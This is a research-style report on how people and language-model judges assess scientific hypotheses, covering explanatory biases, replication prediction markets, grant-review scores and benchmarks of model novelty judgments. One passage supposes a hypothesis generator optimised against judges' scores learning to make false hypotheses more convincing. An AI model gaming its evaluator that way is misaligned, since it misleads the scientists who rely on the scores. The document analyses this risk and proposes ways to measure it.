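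Other experiments have found a preference for complexity. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* describes work by Zemla and colleagues in which people preferred an explanation with two causal mechanisms to one with either mechanism alone. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* adds that people like longer explanations, and ones that give the phenomenon a label that explains nothing. Zemla's findings may be compatible with Lombrozo's. Lombrozo's explanations competed with each other, whereas Zemla's two mechanisms could both be true, so the explanation with both may have seemed more complete.

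People also tend to prefer explanations that cover more of the known facts. In *Explanatory Coherence in Social Explanations*, Read and Marcus-Newhall (1993) described a woman with nausea, weight gain and fatigue. People rated pregnancy, which accounts for all three symptoms, a better explanation than separate causes that each accounted for one.

People seem to find an explanation less plausible when it predicts extra facts that nobody has checked. Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2011), in *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Scope*, compared a cause that predicts only the observed effect with one that also predicts a second effect nobody has looked for. If the causes are equally common, the evidence doesn't favor either, but people tended to choose the narrower one. A judge with this bias would penalize a hypothesis for making an additional prediction, even though the prediction gives researchers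 another way to test it.

### Promotional wording

*Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) examined the wording of tens of thousands of funded and rejected grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, the US National Science Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder. Applications with a higher share of promotional words were up to twice as likely to be funded.

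This is a correlation, and the words may have carried real information. By the researchers' measures, the more promotional applications were also more innovative, and papers from the funded ones later received more citations. Citations are another form of approval, so they don't show that the underlying ideas were true, but these results do suggest that promotional wording isn't pure noise. The correlation also doesn't show what would happen if every applicant used the same words.

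### The feeling of understanding

One account of why such features work comes from the philosopher J. D. Trout, who argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that the feeling of having understood something is a poor sign that the explanation is correct. He traces the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once one knows it. A false explanation can produce the same feeling as a true one, and readers who lack the background to follow a true explanation may not have the feeling at all.

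Nobody can investigate everything, so people need some signal that they have looked into a question long enough. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that a sense of clarity serves as that signal. Someone who wants to prevent further questions can therefore make an idea feel clear, and Nguyen suggests that conspiracy theories and bureaucratic metrics both work this way.

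Trout's argument implies that judges should discount their satisfaction with a hypothesis. Nguyen's is more worrying for anyone screening hypotheses, because it suggests that the most persuasive ones will get the least scrutiny. A reviewer will look for the flaw in a muddled proposal but may accept a clear one with the same flaw. Nguyen's argument is philosophical, and the rating experiments above don't test it, because they measured what readers thought of a text, not how long they kept checking it.

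### When the same features are evidence

Simplicity can be a good reason to believe something. If each of three diseases independently affects one person in 100, a person is 100 times as likely to have the first as to have both of the others. This depends on the diseases being about equally common. If the first affects one person in 1,000 and each of the others affects one in 10, a person is 10 times as likely to have both of the others as to have the first. Counting causes is therefore only a rough substitute for knowing their probabilities.

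A simple hypothesis also can fit fewer possible results. If a theory fits any of ten results equally well, it gives each a probability of only one in ten. A theory that allows only the result that occurred gets ten times as much support from it. But this advantage comes from ruling out the other results, and a hypothesis stated in a short sentence can fit as many results as one stated in a long sentence.

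A mechanism is evidence for a hypothesis when other experiments have established its steps. Suppose one laboratory has shown that a drug blocks an enzyme, and another has shown that blocking the enzyme lowers blood pressure. Together these results make it more probable that the drug lowers blood pressure. Proposing an enzyme that nobody has studied adds a claim that could be false even if the drug works, and doesn't make it more probable that the drug works.

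Coherence can also make a hypothesis seem more plausible than it should, because agreement between its parts is strong evidence only if they came from independent sources. Suppose a claim has a 10% probability of being true, and a witness is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. Two independent witnesses raise the probability to 50%, but if the second merely repeats the first, it rises only to 25%. When a language model writes a hypothesis together with its rationale and mechanism, their agreement is mostly like one witness repeating the same report. Citations to real experiments can add independent evidence, provided that someone checks that the papers exist and contain the results attributed to them.

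### One claim, rewritten

The hypothesis below, about a drug called compound K, starts as a bare claim and gains one addition at a time. The hypothesis, drug and probabilities are all invented. Each probability is for everything stated up to that point.

| Hypothesis | Probability | What there is to test |
|---|---|---|
| Compound K slows the growth of pancreatic tumors in mice | 20% | Whether tumors grow more slowly in treated mice |
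| ...by making tumor cells behave as though they were short of energy | 10% | Very little, until someone decides what to measure |
| ...through the AMPK pathway | 4% | Whether the drug stops working in tumors that lack AMPK |
| ...so that treated tumors are at least 30% smaller after four weeks | 2% | Whether the reduction reaches 30% |

AMPK is an enzyme that senses when a cell is low on energy and slows the cell's growth. The final version sounds as though its writer knows a lot about the drug, but it is only a tenth as probable as the first.

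The vague mechanism makes the claim more convincing but hardly more testable, since so many changes in a cell could count as a response to low energy. Naming AMPK helps if someone will actually test the drug on tumors that lack AMPK. Finding that AMPK is active in treated tumors would be much weaker support, because many kinds of stress activate it. The name has much the same effect on a reader who can't run or assess such a test as the irrelevant frontal-lobe circuits.

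The predicted effect size helps most in testing the hypothesis. Suppose a small experiment shows some reduction 95% of the time if K works and 50% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing some reduction then raises the probability that K works from 20% to only about 32%. Now suppose a reduction of at least 30% occurs half the time if K works and 2% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing a reduction that large raises the probability from 20% to about 86%. Writing the number down beforehand also keeps the experimenters from counting any small reduction as a success.

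Added detail can make a hypothesis both less probable and more useful. A judge who gives a single score for plausibility will confuse the two. It would be better to ask separately how probable the claim is without the added detail, what evidence supports each addition, and which result would count against the hypothesis. Promotional wording, such as calling a drug a "groundbreaking metabolic therapy", would not change any of those answers.

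### What a language model can add for free

A language model can write the last version of that hypothesis about as easily as the first. It can also add an equation, a reference to a more fundamental science or a paragraph of promotional wording, whether or not the hypothesis is true. It can make an idea seem broad by listing ten puzzles that the idea "would explain" without deriving any of them.

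Some of these features were probably better evidence in the past than they are now. Writing fluently about AMPK once took years of study, so the vocabulary was a reasonable sign that the writer knew the subject. Promotional wording may also have been informative, if applicants who overclaimed risked their reputations. A generator can produce both the vocabulary and the promotional wording without years of laboratory work or a reputation to lose.

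A feature is worth rewarding if it is harder to attach to a false hypothesis than to a true one. A mechanism whose every step rests on a real, checked experiment meets that condition reasonably well, as does a short formula that fits data the generator had no access to. The 30% in the last version of the claim takes no effort to write, and it becomes hard to fake only if someone runs the experiment and records the generator's misses.

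## How well people's judgments predict which findings hold up

Rating experiments show that irrelevant features can sway readers, but not how often readers end up wrong. Replication projects give a better idea of that. In a replication, researchers repeat a published experiment with new participants, usually more than in the original, and check whether the effect appears again. In several large projects, other researchers forecast the results before anyone knew them.

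A replication provides an outcome rather than just another opinion, even though it is an imperfect test of truth. A true effect can fail to show up in an unlucky sample, and a false one can show up by chance.

### Betting on replications

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues set up markets on 44 studies that the Reproducibility Project: Psychology was repeating. Each participant received $100 to trade contracts that would pay $1 if a given study replicated and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks a study has a 70% chance of replicating expects to gain by buying its contract for less than 70 cents or selling it for more. The final price is therefore a rough estimate of how likely the traders, as a group, think the study is to replicate.

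By the time Dreber and colleagues published, 41 of the replications were complete. Sixteen (39%) had succeeded, which in nearly every case meant finding a statistically significant effect in the original direction. If any price above 50 cents counts as a forecast of success, the markets were right about 29 of the 41 studies (71%). The average of the traders' answers to a survey they took before trading was right 58% of the time. Weighting the answers by self-rated expertise lowered that to 50%.

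*Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) did the same for 18 economics experiments. A 2018 project led by Camerer covered 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, eight of which failed to replicate (Center for Open Science, 2018, *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?*). *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the forecasts from these three projects and from Many Labs 2, in which many laboratories repeated each psychology experiment.

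| Project | Findings | Replicated | Markets right | Surveys right | Same guess every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 37.5% | 70% | 58% | 62.5% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Nature and Science | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

The last column shows how often someone would be right by always guessing the more common outcome. In economics, neither the market nor the survey beat that rate. Over all four projects combined, the markets clearly beat it, but their lead over the surveys is small enough to be due to chance.

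The markets were right more often when they predicted failure than when they predicted success. Of the 31 findings they expected to fail, only 3 replicated, but of the 72 they expected to succeed, 25 failed. A price of at least 50 cents, which meant the market expected success, was therefore given to 47 of the 50 findings that replicated and 25 of the 53 that didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 2. If a judge were as accurate about new hypotheses, its approval would raise a base rate of 10% to only about 18%, while its rejection would lower it to about 1%.

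Some of the 25 apparent mistakes may not have been mistakes. In the psychology and economics projects, the replicators chose sample sizes that would probably detect an effect as large as the original one. Published effects tend to be exaggerated, so these replications could have missed real but smaller effects. Even so, forecasters seem to be too optimistic. The average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, and 49% did.

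Later work has mostly found the same modest skill. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered classic studies in social psychology and decision-making, 57% of which replicated. Market prices correlated at 0.43 with the outcomes, compared with 0.58 in the pooled data. The survey forecasts correlated at 0.26, with an interval that included zero.

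Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, used market prices to choose which studies to repeat. After 162 social scientists had traded on whether 41 online experiments would replicate, the team repeated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and 2 chosen at random from the rest. Ten of the top 12 replicated (83%), as did four of the bottom 12 (33%). This is encouraging for anyone who wants to rank hypotheses before testing them, but the comparison leaves out nearly all the studies with middling prices, where forecasts are least useful. The groups are also small, so the 95% interval for the top group's replication rate runs from 52% to 98%.

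The largest effort so far is SCORE, a program on the credibility of social and behavioral research funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), found that 49% of 164 papers replicated. Its forecasting study, Mody and colleagues' *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, collected predictions for 3,000 papers but had only 37 independent replications to check them against. Prediction markets and incentivized surveys correctly predicted 73% of these, and a method based on structured group discussion correctly predicted 68%. A single replication changes the accuracy by almost 3 percentage points, so the difference between the methods means little.

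The program's overview, the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), reports 76% and 78% for human forecasts. These are each approach's best results across several measures, so the lower figures are a better guide to what to expect. The overview also reports that none of the program's three automated forecasting methods was consistently effective.

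### How much the p-value contributes

Forecasters could read the original paper as well as the claim, including the paper's sample size and p-value. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

In the pooled data, about 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. These rates imply that predicting replication for only the first group would have been right for about 75 of the 103 findings. The markets were also right for 75. Their prices still carried more information, because a price can express degrees of confidence. The correlation with outcomes was 0.58 for prices and 0.46 for the two p-value groups.

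Two other projects suggest that much of the forecasters' skill could come from reading statistics. Camerer and colleagues found that sample sizes and p-values tracked replication more closely than the forecasters' beliefs did. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, the organizers set each market's starting price from the claim's p-value. The starting prices classified 76% of the claims correctly, and the prices after trading classified 69%. The drop may well be due to chance, but there was no sign that trading improved on the p-value.

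Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, come closer to measuring how well plausibility alone predicts replication. They asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to evaluate 27 well-known findings, roughly half of which had replicated. Participants were right about 59% of the time, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. Plausibility therefore helps even non-experts predict replication, but not by much. Experts who saw only the claims might do better, but this experiment didn't test that.

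### Surprising findings

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported the full results of the psychology project. Of 97 studies with positive findings, 36% replicated. The more surprising raters found an effect, the less likely it was to replicate, with a correlation of −0.24. Surprise explained only about 6% of the variation, so many findings didn't fit this pattern. Hoogeveen and colleagues similarly concluded that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate, as quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*.

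Many positive findings can be false even if nobody does bad research. Suppose experiments detect 80% of true effects and give false positives for 5% of false hypotheses. If researchers test 1,000 hypotheses and half are true, they get 400 true positives and 25 false ones, so 94% of their positive findings are true. If only 10% of the hypotheses are true, the same experiments produce 80 true positives and 45 false ones, and the share falls to 64%.

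Wilson and Wixted (2018), in *The Prior Odds of Testing a True Effect in Cognitive and Social Psychology*, use this reasoning to explain why about half of the cognitive psychology findings replicated but only a quarter of those in social psychology did. They estimate that social psychologists were testing hypotheses that were less likely to be true to begin with. In their view, a field may reasonably prefer risky ideas that would matter more if true, but it then needs stronger evidence before it accepts a positive result.

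Dreber and colleagues estimated the base rate by working backward from market prices, using each study's power and significance level. The median hypothesis had an 8.8% probability of being true before the first experiment and 56% after its positive result. They suggest that the first figure may be low because top journals favor surprising findings. The estimate assumes that the original studies' stated error rates are accurate. If researchers had tried several analyses and reported the best one, a positive result would be weaker evidence, and the hypotheses would have to have been more probable at the start to reach the same market price.

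A judge who rewards novelty could have the same effect as those journals. If novel hypotheses are less often true, favoring them lowers the share of true hypotheses on the list, even if the wording doesn't mislead the judge. The loss may be worth accepting, but the developers need to know about it when they decide how much testing an idea needs.

Surprising findings might also get more attention than the evidence justifies. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations of papers from the psychology, economics, and Nature and Science replication projects. Papers that failed to replicate had about 153 more citations on average. The gap didn't close after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy propose that reviewers may apply lower standards when a result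 is interesting.

The size of that gap is uncertain because a few papers get far more citations than the rest, so a handful of famous failures can shift the average in a small sample. The comparison also can't show that reviewers relaxed their standards, because it includes only papers they accepted. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality in the behavioural and brain sciences* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) found citations to be a weak and inconsistent predictor of several measures of quality, including replication. It seems safer to conclude that citations are a poor predictor of whether a finding will replicate than that highly cited findings are less likely to replicate.

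### Grant scores and later results

Grant reviewers judge proposals before anyone has done the work, so their task is closer to judging new hypotheses. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) followed more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Among these, grants with review scores one standard deviation worse had, on average, 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The relationship held after adjusting for applicants' publication records, earlier grants and institutions, so the scores seem to reflect more than reputation.

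Other researchers have found a much weaker relationship, or none, between grants' review scores and their later results. Danthi and colleagues found no association between review rankings and citations among nearly 1,500 heart-research grants (*Percentile ranking and citation impact of a large cohort of National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute-funded cardiovascular R01 grants*, 2014). Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalyzed Li and Agha's data, keeping only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20%. They concluded that the scores were poor at distinguishing more productive projects from less productive ones (*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, 2016).

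These results are less contradictory than they look, because all three studies cover only funded grants. Reviewers had already removed most of the weak proposals, and the remaining ones have similar scores. This narrowing, called range restriction, lowers the correlation between score and outcome even if the reviewers' skill is unchanged.

The normal model from earlier in this report gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between score and outcome among all applications, and $u$ the standard deviation of scores among funded applications divided by that among all applications. The correlation among funded applications is then

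$$r = \frac{\rho u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}.$$

If reviewers fund the top 20% of applications, the standard deviation of scores among the funded ones is about 0.47 times that among all applications ($u$ ≈ 0.47). A correlation of 0.5 between scores and outcomes among all applications then shrinks to about 0.26 among the funded ones, so the scores explain about 7% of the variation in outcomes instead of 25%. Reviewers may therefore be good at rejecting weak proposals even if the correlation among funded grants is weak. But a weak correlation does suggest that they can't reliably rank the good proposals, which matters if an agency has money for only half of them.

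If a laboratory tests only the ideas that a judge of hypotheses ranks highest, the results can't show whether the judge was right to reject the others. The judge could look useless on the tested ideas and still be screening out many worse ones. Testing some low-ranked ideas would settle the matter. Most funding agencies have no equivalent test, because they rarely fund proposals that their reviewers disliked.

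Besides range restriction, another difficulty is that citations are a form of approval, so a grant that produced a famous but false finding would count as a success in all of these studies.

Reviewers also seem to treat novelty in a proposal differently from surprise in a finished result. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, creating 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws.

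Boudreau and colleagues interpret the lower scores for novel proposals as bias, but those scores aren't necessarily mistaken. A novel idea may well be less likely to work, and the experiment didn't compare the scores with the proposals' results when carried out. It does show that a panel's scores can depend on who happens to read a proposal, and that a panel can mark down novelty where a journal favors it.

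### From published findings to new hypotheses

Replication forecasters judge a claim that has already passed one test, and they can see its results. A judge of a new hypothesis usually sees only the argument for it and perhaps a summary of related work. The markets' 73% accuracy therefore can't be applied to judges of AI-generated hypotheses.

In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, researchers bet on 22 hypotheses in another DARPA program before each was tested in a new experiment. They had no original result or p-value to consult, and neither the markets nor the surveys predicted the results well. With only 22 hypotheses, the study could easily have missed a modest amount of skill, so it doesn't show that researchers have none. Still, their task was closer to judging new hypotheses than the task in any of the replication markets.

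Judges could also do better on new hypotheses, because published findings have already been screened by their authors, editors and reviewers. Most of the obviously bad ideas are therefore missing from the replication projects, which is another case of range restriction. A generator's raw output may contain many ideas that any competent reader would reject, and a judge who only removed those could raise precision considerably. Which effect is larger probably varies by field and by generator, and these studies can't settle it.

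Optimization makes it even harder to apply these results to a hypothesis generator. The researchers who wrote the replicated papers wanted to persuade reviewers, and some had presumably learned what reviewers like. But nobody had rewritten the papers thousands of times to raise the forecasters' prices, or trained the researchers on those prices. The likelihood ratio of 2 applies to forecasters judging papers like these, and it could fall toward 1 if a generator learned to make its false hypotheses more convincing.

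A laboratory could directly measure how training a generator on forecasters' scores affects the accuracy of their forecasts. The same forecasters would judge hypotheses the generator produced before and after the training, and the laboratory would then test a random sample from each set. Dreber and colleagues suggested a similar design to save money on replications, in which people trade on many studies and the organizers repeat only a few, chosen at random after the market closes. Traders who don't know which studies will be repeated have a reason to forecast all of them carefully, so a few dozen experiments could check forecasts for a much longer list.

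## How language models judge research ideas

Human forecasters are somewhat better than chance at predicting which findings will replicate. Most hypothesis generators use a language model as the judge instead of a person, because it can score thousands of ideas without anyone reading them. Researchers have compared these models' scores with experts' opinions and with papers published later, but both are also proxies for whether an idea is true.

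### Scores, comparisons and searches

The simplest model judge is a language model prompted with an idea, a rubric and a request for a score. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) uses a five-point rubric for novelty. An idea gets a 1 if all of it exists in earlier work, a 3 if it combines known approaches in a new way, and a 5 if it is absent from earlier work and might open new directions. The model writes a short justification along with the score.

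Developers can also show the model two ideas and ask which is better. This avoids having to decide what a score of 3 means, but the answer may depend on which idea comes first. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each comparison three times in each order and takes the majority verdict, counting an even split as a tie. Systems that rank ideas by Elo rating rely on many such comparisons.

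Some judges also search the literature. A program turns the idea's main claims into search queries and adds the abstracts it finds to the judge's prompt. A search can show that someone has already had the idea, but seldom whether an untested idea would work.

### Agreement with scientists

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, compared model judges with thousands of scientists. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any dimension of the survey, which *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* also covers. The researchers started from 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. A language model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed and some background, and the researchers discarded any text that revealed the paper's own hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses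 from the puzzle and background alone.

Each author received five of these hypotheses and rated each from 1 to 9 on its novelty, its feasibility, its probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt it. 6,749 scientists took part and returned 25,139 sets of ratings. Some stopped early, so only 5,259 gave usable ratings.

Three models rated the hypotheses using the same rubric: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web. Their scores bunched in the upper middle of the scale, and encouraging the models to use extreme scores made little difference. All three date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

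Bao and colleagues also tested how often judges picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated higher out of two. On novelty, every existing method that scored the hypotheses one at a time was near chance or below it, including measures of word overlap, distance from the source text and statistical surprise. They then trained a reward model on the scientists' own comparisons. If a scientist rated hypothesis $a$ above hypothesis $b$ by $m$ points, training minimized

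$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b) - \lambda m\big),$$

where $r$ is the model's score, $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is a constant. This pushes the score of the preferred hypothesis above the other's, and further above it when the scientist's ratings were far apart.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
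| o4-mini, rating each hypothesis separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini, comparing the two directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Trained reward model, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained reward model, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

When o4-mini rated the two hypotheses separately, its accuracy fell below 50% on novelty and feasibility, apparently because it often gave both the same score, which counted as a wrong answer. Comparing the hypotheses directly worked better, but the verdicts changed when Bao and colleagues swapped the order of the hypotheses or rephrased the question.

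The human benchmark is how often two reviewers prefer the same paper when comparing a pair from the same conference, which was 61% in data from 46 conferences. If scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between the two reviewers' scores. A correlation of 0.35 with scientists is therefore less bad than it sounds, though the comparison is rough because the fields and tasks differ.

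The trained reward model beat 61%, but its prompt included the scientist's own hypotheses, which the reviewers did not have. Scientists tended to favor ideas that resembled their own, so part of the model's success may come from predicting one person's taste.

Nobody tested the hypotheses, so these ratings measure opinion, and even the rating for "probability of being true" is a guess. Scientists rated hypotheses similar to their own as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. They may have been right, since they know their subject, or they may have overrated their own way of thinking.

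Low agreement with experts is also weak evidence of whether a judge is accurate. Suppose the scientists' ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, and a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. The judge's correlation with the truth could then be anything from −0.64 to 0.99, because the judge might be right or wrong wherever it differs from the scientists. Narrowing that range requires data on how the ideas turned out when tested.

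Bao and colleagues also found that the models proposed very few null hypotheses, such as the claim that a treatment has no effect. Scientists don't propose many either, but every model proposed them less often than scientists did. This is probably because journals mostly publish positive findings, so the models' training text contains few null ones. If only one in ten proposed effects is real, the corresponding null hypothesis is true nine times out of ten, so a generator that leaves these out misses many true claims. This matters less in practice, because an experiment on whether a drug works also tests whether it doesn't. The main loss is that the generator rarely suggests doubting an effect that everyone takes for granted.

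### Ideas that reviewers called unoriginal

Schopf and Färber tested seven models on a benchmark called RINoBench, which they built from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. They kept only papers whose reviewers roughly agreed about novelty, and used a language model to condense each into a short idea. The models scored 277 of these ideas with the five-point rubric. Fifteen of the ideas had the lowest grade from the reviewers, but no model gave that grade to any of them.

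Most of the models' grades were 3s and 4s. The two most accurate models, GPT-5 and o3, were off by 0.93 points on average, whereas giving every idea a 3 would have been off by 0.86. GPT-5 also had the highest average F1 score, which combines how many of the ideas at a given grade a judge finds with how often it is right when it gives that grade. GPT-5 scored 17.2 out of 100, while guessing at random among the five grades would score about 18.5.

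The models' justifications were much better than their grades. According to a check by GPT-4.1, the justifications included most of the reviewers' arguments and seldom contained made-up facts about earlier work. A convincing justification is therefore poor evidence that the accompanying grade is right. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since the reviewers had read the whole paper and the models saw only a summary and some related abstracts.

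A developer who uses such a judge to discard every idea graded 1 will discard almost nothing. Keeping only the top-scoring ideas might work better, but not if nearly all ideas score 3 or 4.

### Verdicts that change with the prompt

Sternlicht and colleagues gave newer models an easier task. They took ICLR 2026 submissions that reviewers had rated highly and praised for originality, and others that reviewers had rated poorly and whose originality they had disputed. In a second version, the less novel ideas came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they had asked for a novel idea without giving it access to the literature.

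When asked whether a single idea was novel, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average F1 score of about 81 on the human ideas and 89 when the less novel ideas were generated. The 89 assumes that the generated ideas were less novel, and a computer science professor who checked 30 pairs, most of which Opus had got wrong, agreed every time. Model judgments of novelty can therefore be informative, at least when the ideas differ a lot.

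The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. One prompt told the judge that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another only asked which idea was novel. Switching from the first to the second changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 56% of the pairs that included a generated idea, and its accuracy fell by 53 points to below chance. At least one of two contradictory verdicts on the same pair must be wrong, regardless of how Sternlicht and colleagues labeled the ideas.

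The usual remedies didn't help much. Searching the literature improved some judges and left others unchanged or worse. In one case, a judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, then changed its verdict after seeing a separate paper on each concept. With less reasoning, performance fell by at most 7 points, and some judges did better.

The wording of a judge's prompt can affect claims that one generator's ideas are more novel than another's. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from stronger and weaker models, changing the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. It also moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points, so a developer could report a large or small gain depending on the prompt.

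### Later papers as a check

One way to avoid relying on opinion is to give a generator only old literature and check whether its ideas resemble later papers. In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) had a Llama model write 200 ideas on ten AI topics. The model could retrieve papers from before June 2023 for half of the ideas and had only the topic for the rest. Jiang compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. Each paper had an impact score based on its citations and whether it appeared at a leading conference. An idea received the highest impact score among the papers it closely resembled, or zero if there were none.

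A second model, Qwen3-32B, rated the same ideas and gave the two groups almost identical overall ratings (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10), although the ideas written with retrieval scored 2.5 times as high on resemblance to later papers. Among the 100 ideas written with retrieval, the resemblance score correlated negatively with judged novelty (−0.29) and judged impact (−0.22), and positively with judged feasibility (+0.25). For the ideas written without retrieval, none of the correlations was clearly different from zero.

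Jiang concludes that language models overrate ideas that merely sound novel. The negative correlation doesn't establish this. A perfect judge of novelty could produce the same result, because an idea unlike anything in the literature is less likely to resemble papers from the next 30 months.

Resemblance to later papers is also a proxy for an idea's quality. A score of zero may mean only that nobody tried the idea. A high score shows that researchers worked on something similar and that others cited it, which is again a form of approval. The matching program mostly measures similarity of topic, so an idea could match a paper that proved it wrong.

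The Llama model's training data ran to December 2023, so it may have included some of the papers the ideas were supposed to anticipate. This could have inflated both groups' scores, though it doesn't obviously explain the difference between them.

### Style and substance

Jiang's examples suggest that judges may reward broad wording. Many of the ideas with high ratings and no matching papers were broad proposals for "holistic frameworks" or "unified approaches". For example, a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI agents got 8 out of 10 and matched no paper, while a specific proposal for making image generators more efficient got 7.33 and matched a real one. These are selected cases, and a vague idea is harder to match with any particular paper, so the examples don't show how much the wording affected the ratings.

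In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) used language models to reconstruct the research questions behind published papers, then asked GPT-5.5 for five questions based on the same background. Two experts and two model judges compared the questions for non-obviousness across 50 papers. The experts preferred the paper's question in 78% and 56% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's in 82% and 52%.

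The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow and tied too closely to the background papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini specifically about this narrowness, its scores also favored the authors' questions. Gemini could apparently detect the weakness, but it had little effect on the scores for non-obviousness, which is a good reason to ask about specific faults separately.

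The judges' preference for GPT-5.5 is less striking than it looks, because the authors had one question and GPT-5.5 had five. If a judge ranked all six at random, a GPT-5.5 question would come first 83% of the time, about as often as Gemini preferred a GPT-5.5 question. Chance is a less likely explanation for the experts' preference for the authors' questions, but the experts may have recognized some of those questions because they came from highly cited papers.

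A proper test of style changes how an idea is presented without changing the idea. Sternlicht and colleagues came close by rewriting abstracts as short plans with a purpose and a mechanism. When judging single ideas, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 lost 6 and 8 points on the set with generated ideas, while the other four judges changed less. Layout can therefore affect a verdict, but the experiment doesn't show that judges reward a particular style. Showing that would take something like the experiments with irrelevant neuroscience, with model judges instead of the readers.

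### Random and shared error

Developers often combine several verdicts to make a judge more reliable. This removes random error, which differs from one verdict to the next, but not shared error, which all the verdicts have in common. If the shared error has variance $b^2$ and each verdict's random error has variance $s^2$, the average of $n$ verdicts has an error variance of

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

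Suppose the ideas' true quality and a single judge's error both have a variance of 1. The judge's correlation with quality is then 0.71. If all the error is random, averaging ten judges raises the correlation to 0.95. If the judges share half of the error variance, averaging ten raises it only to 0.80, and adding more judges can't raise it above 0.82.

In Sternlicht and colleagues' tests on single ideas, asking each judge once instead of three times changed the score by less than 5 points, while rewording the prompt changed it by up to 13. Repeating the same prompt would therefore leave much of the error. Combining different models' judgments doesn't necessarily help either. On RINoBench, none of the seven models gave the lowest grade to any of the 15 ideas that should have received it, so a majority vote among them would have missed all 15 too.

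Sinhahajari and colleagues found that their two model judges agreed with each other on 52% of the questions and with the experts on only 22 to 40%. Both judges usually favored GPT-5.5, which alone would have made them agree on about 47% of the questions, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they made the same errors on particular questions.

Other evidence is more favorable to model judges. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had 50 people with graduate training compare pairs of research reports written by AI systems. A model judge agreed with individual participants 68% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 58% of the time. The study used only ten pairs, and the reports described completed work rather than untested ideas. A judge that follows the experts' majority view will also share any mistake that most of them make.

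Generators and judges may also share errors, because they learn from much of the same text. If a false claim is common in that text, one model may propose it and another may score it highly. An experiment can reveal this mistake, unlike a check of whether the models agree. Scientists on a panel share errors too, though some of their biases may partly cancel. If each scientist favors ideas like their own, they will favor different ideas unless they all come from the same school of thought.

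## Tournaments in which a system ranks its own hypotheses

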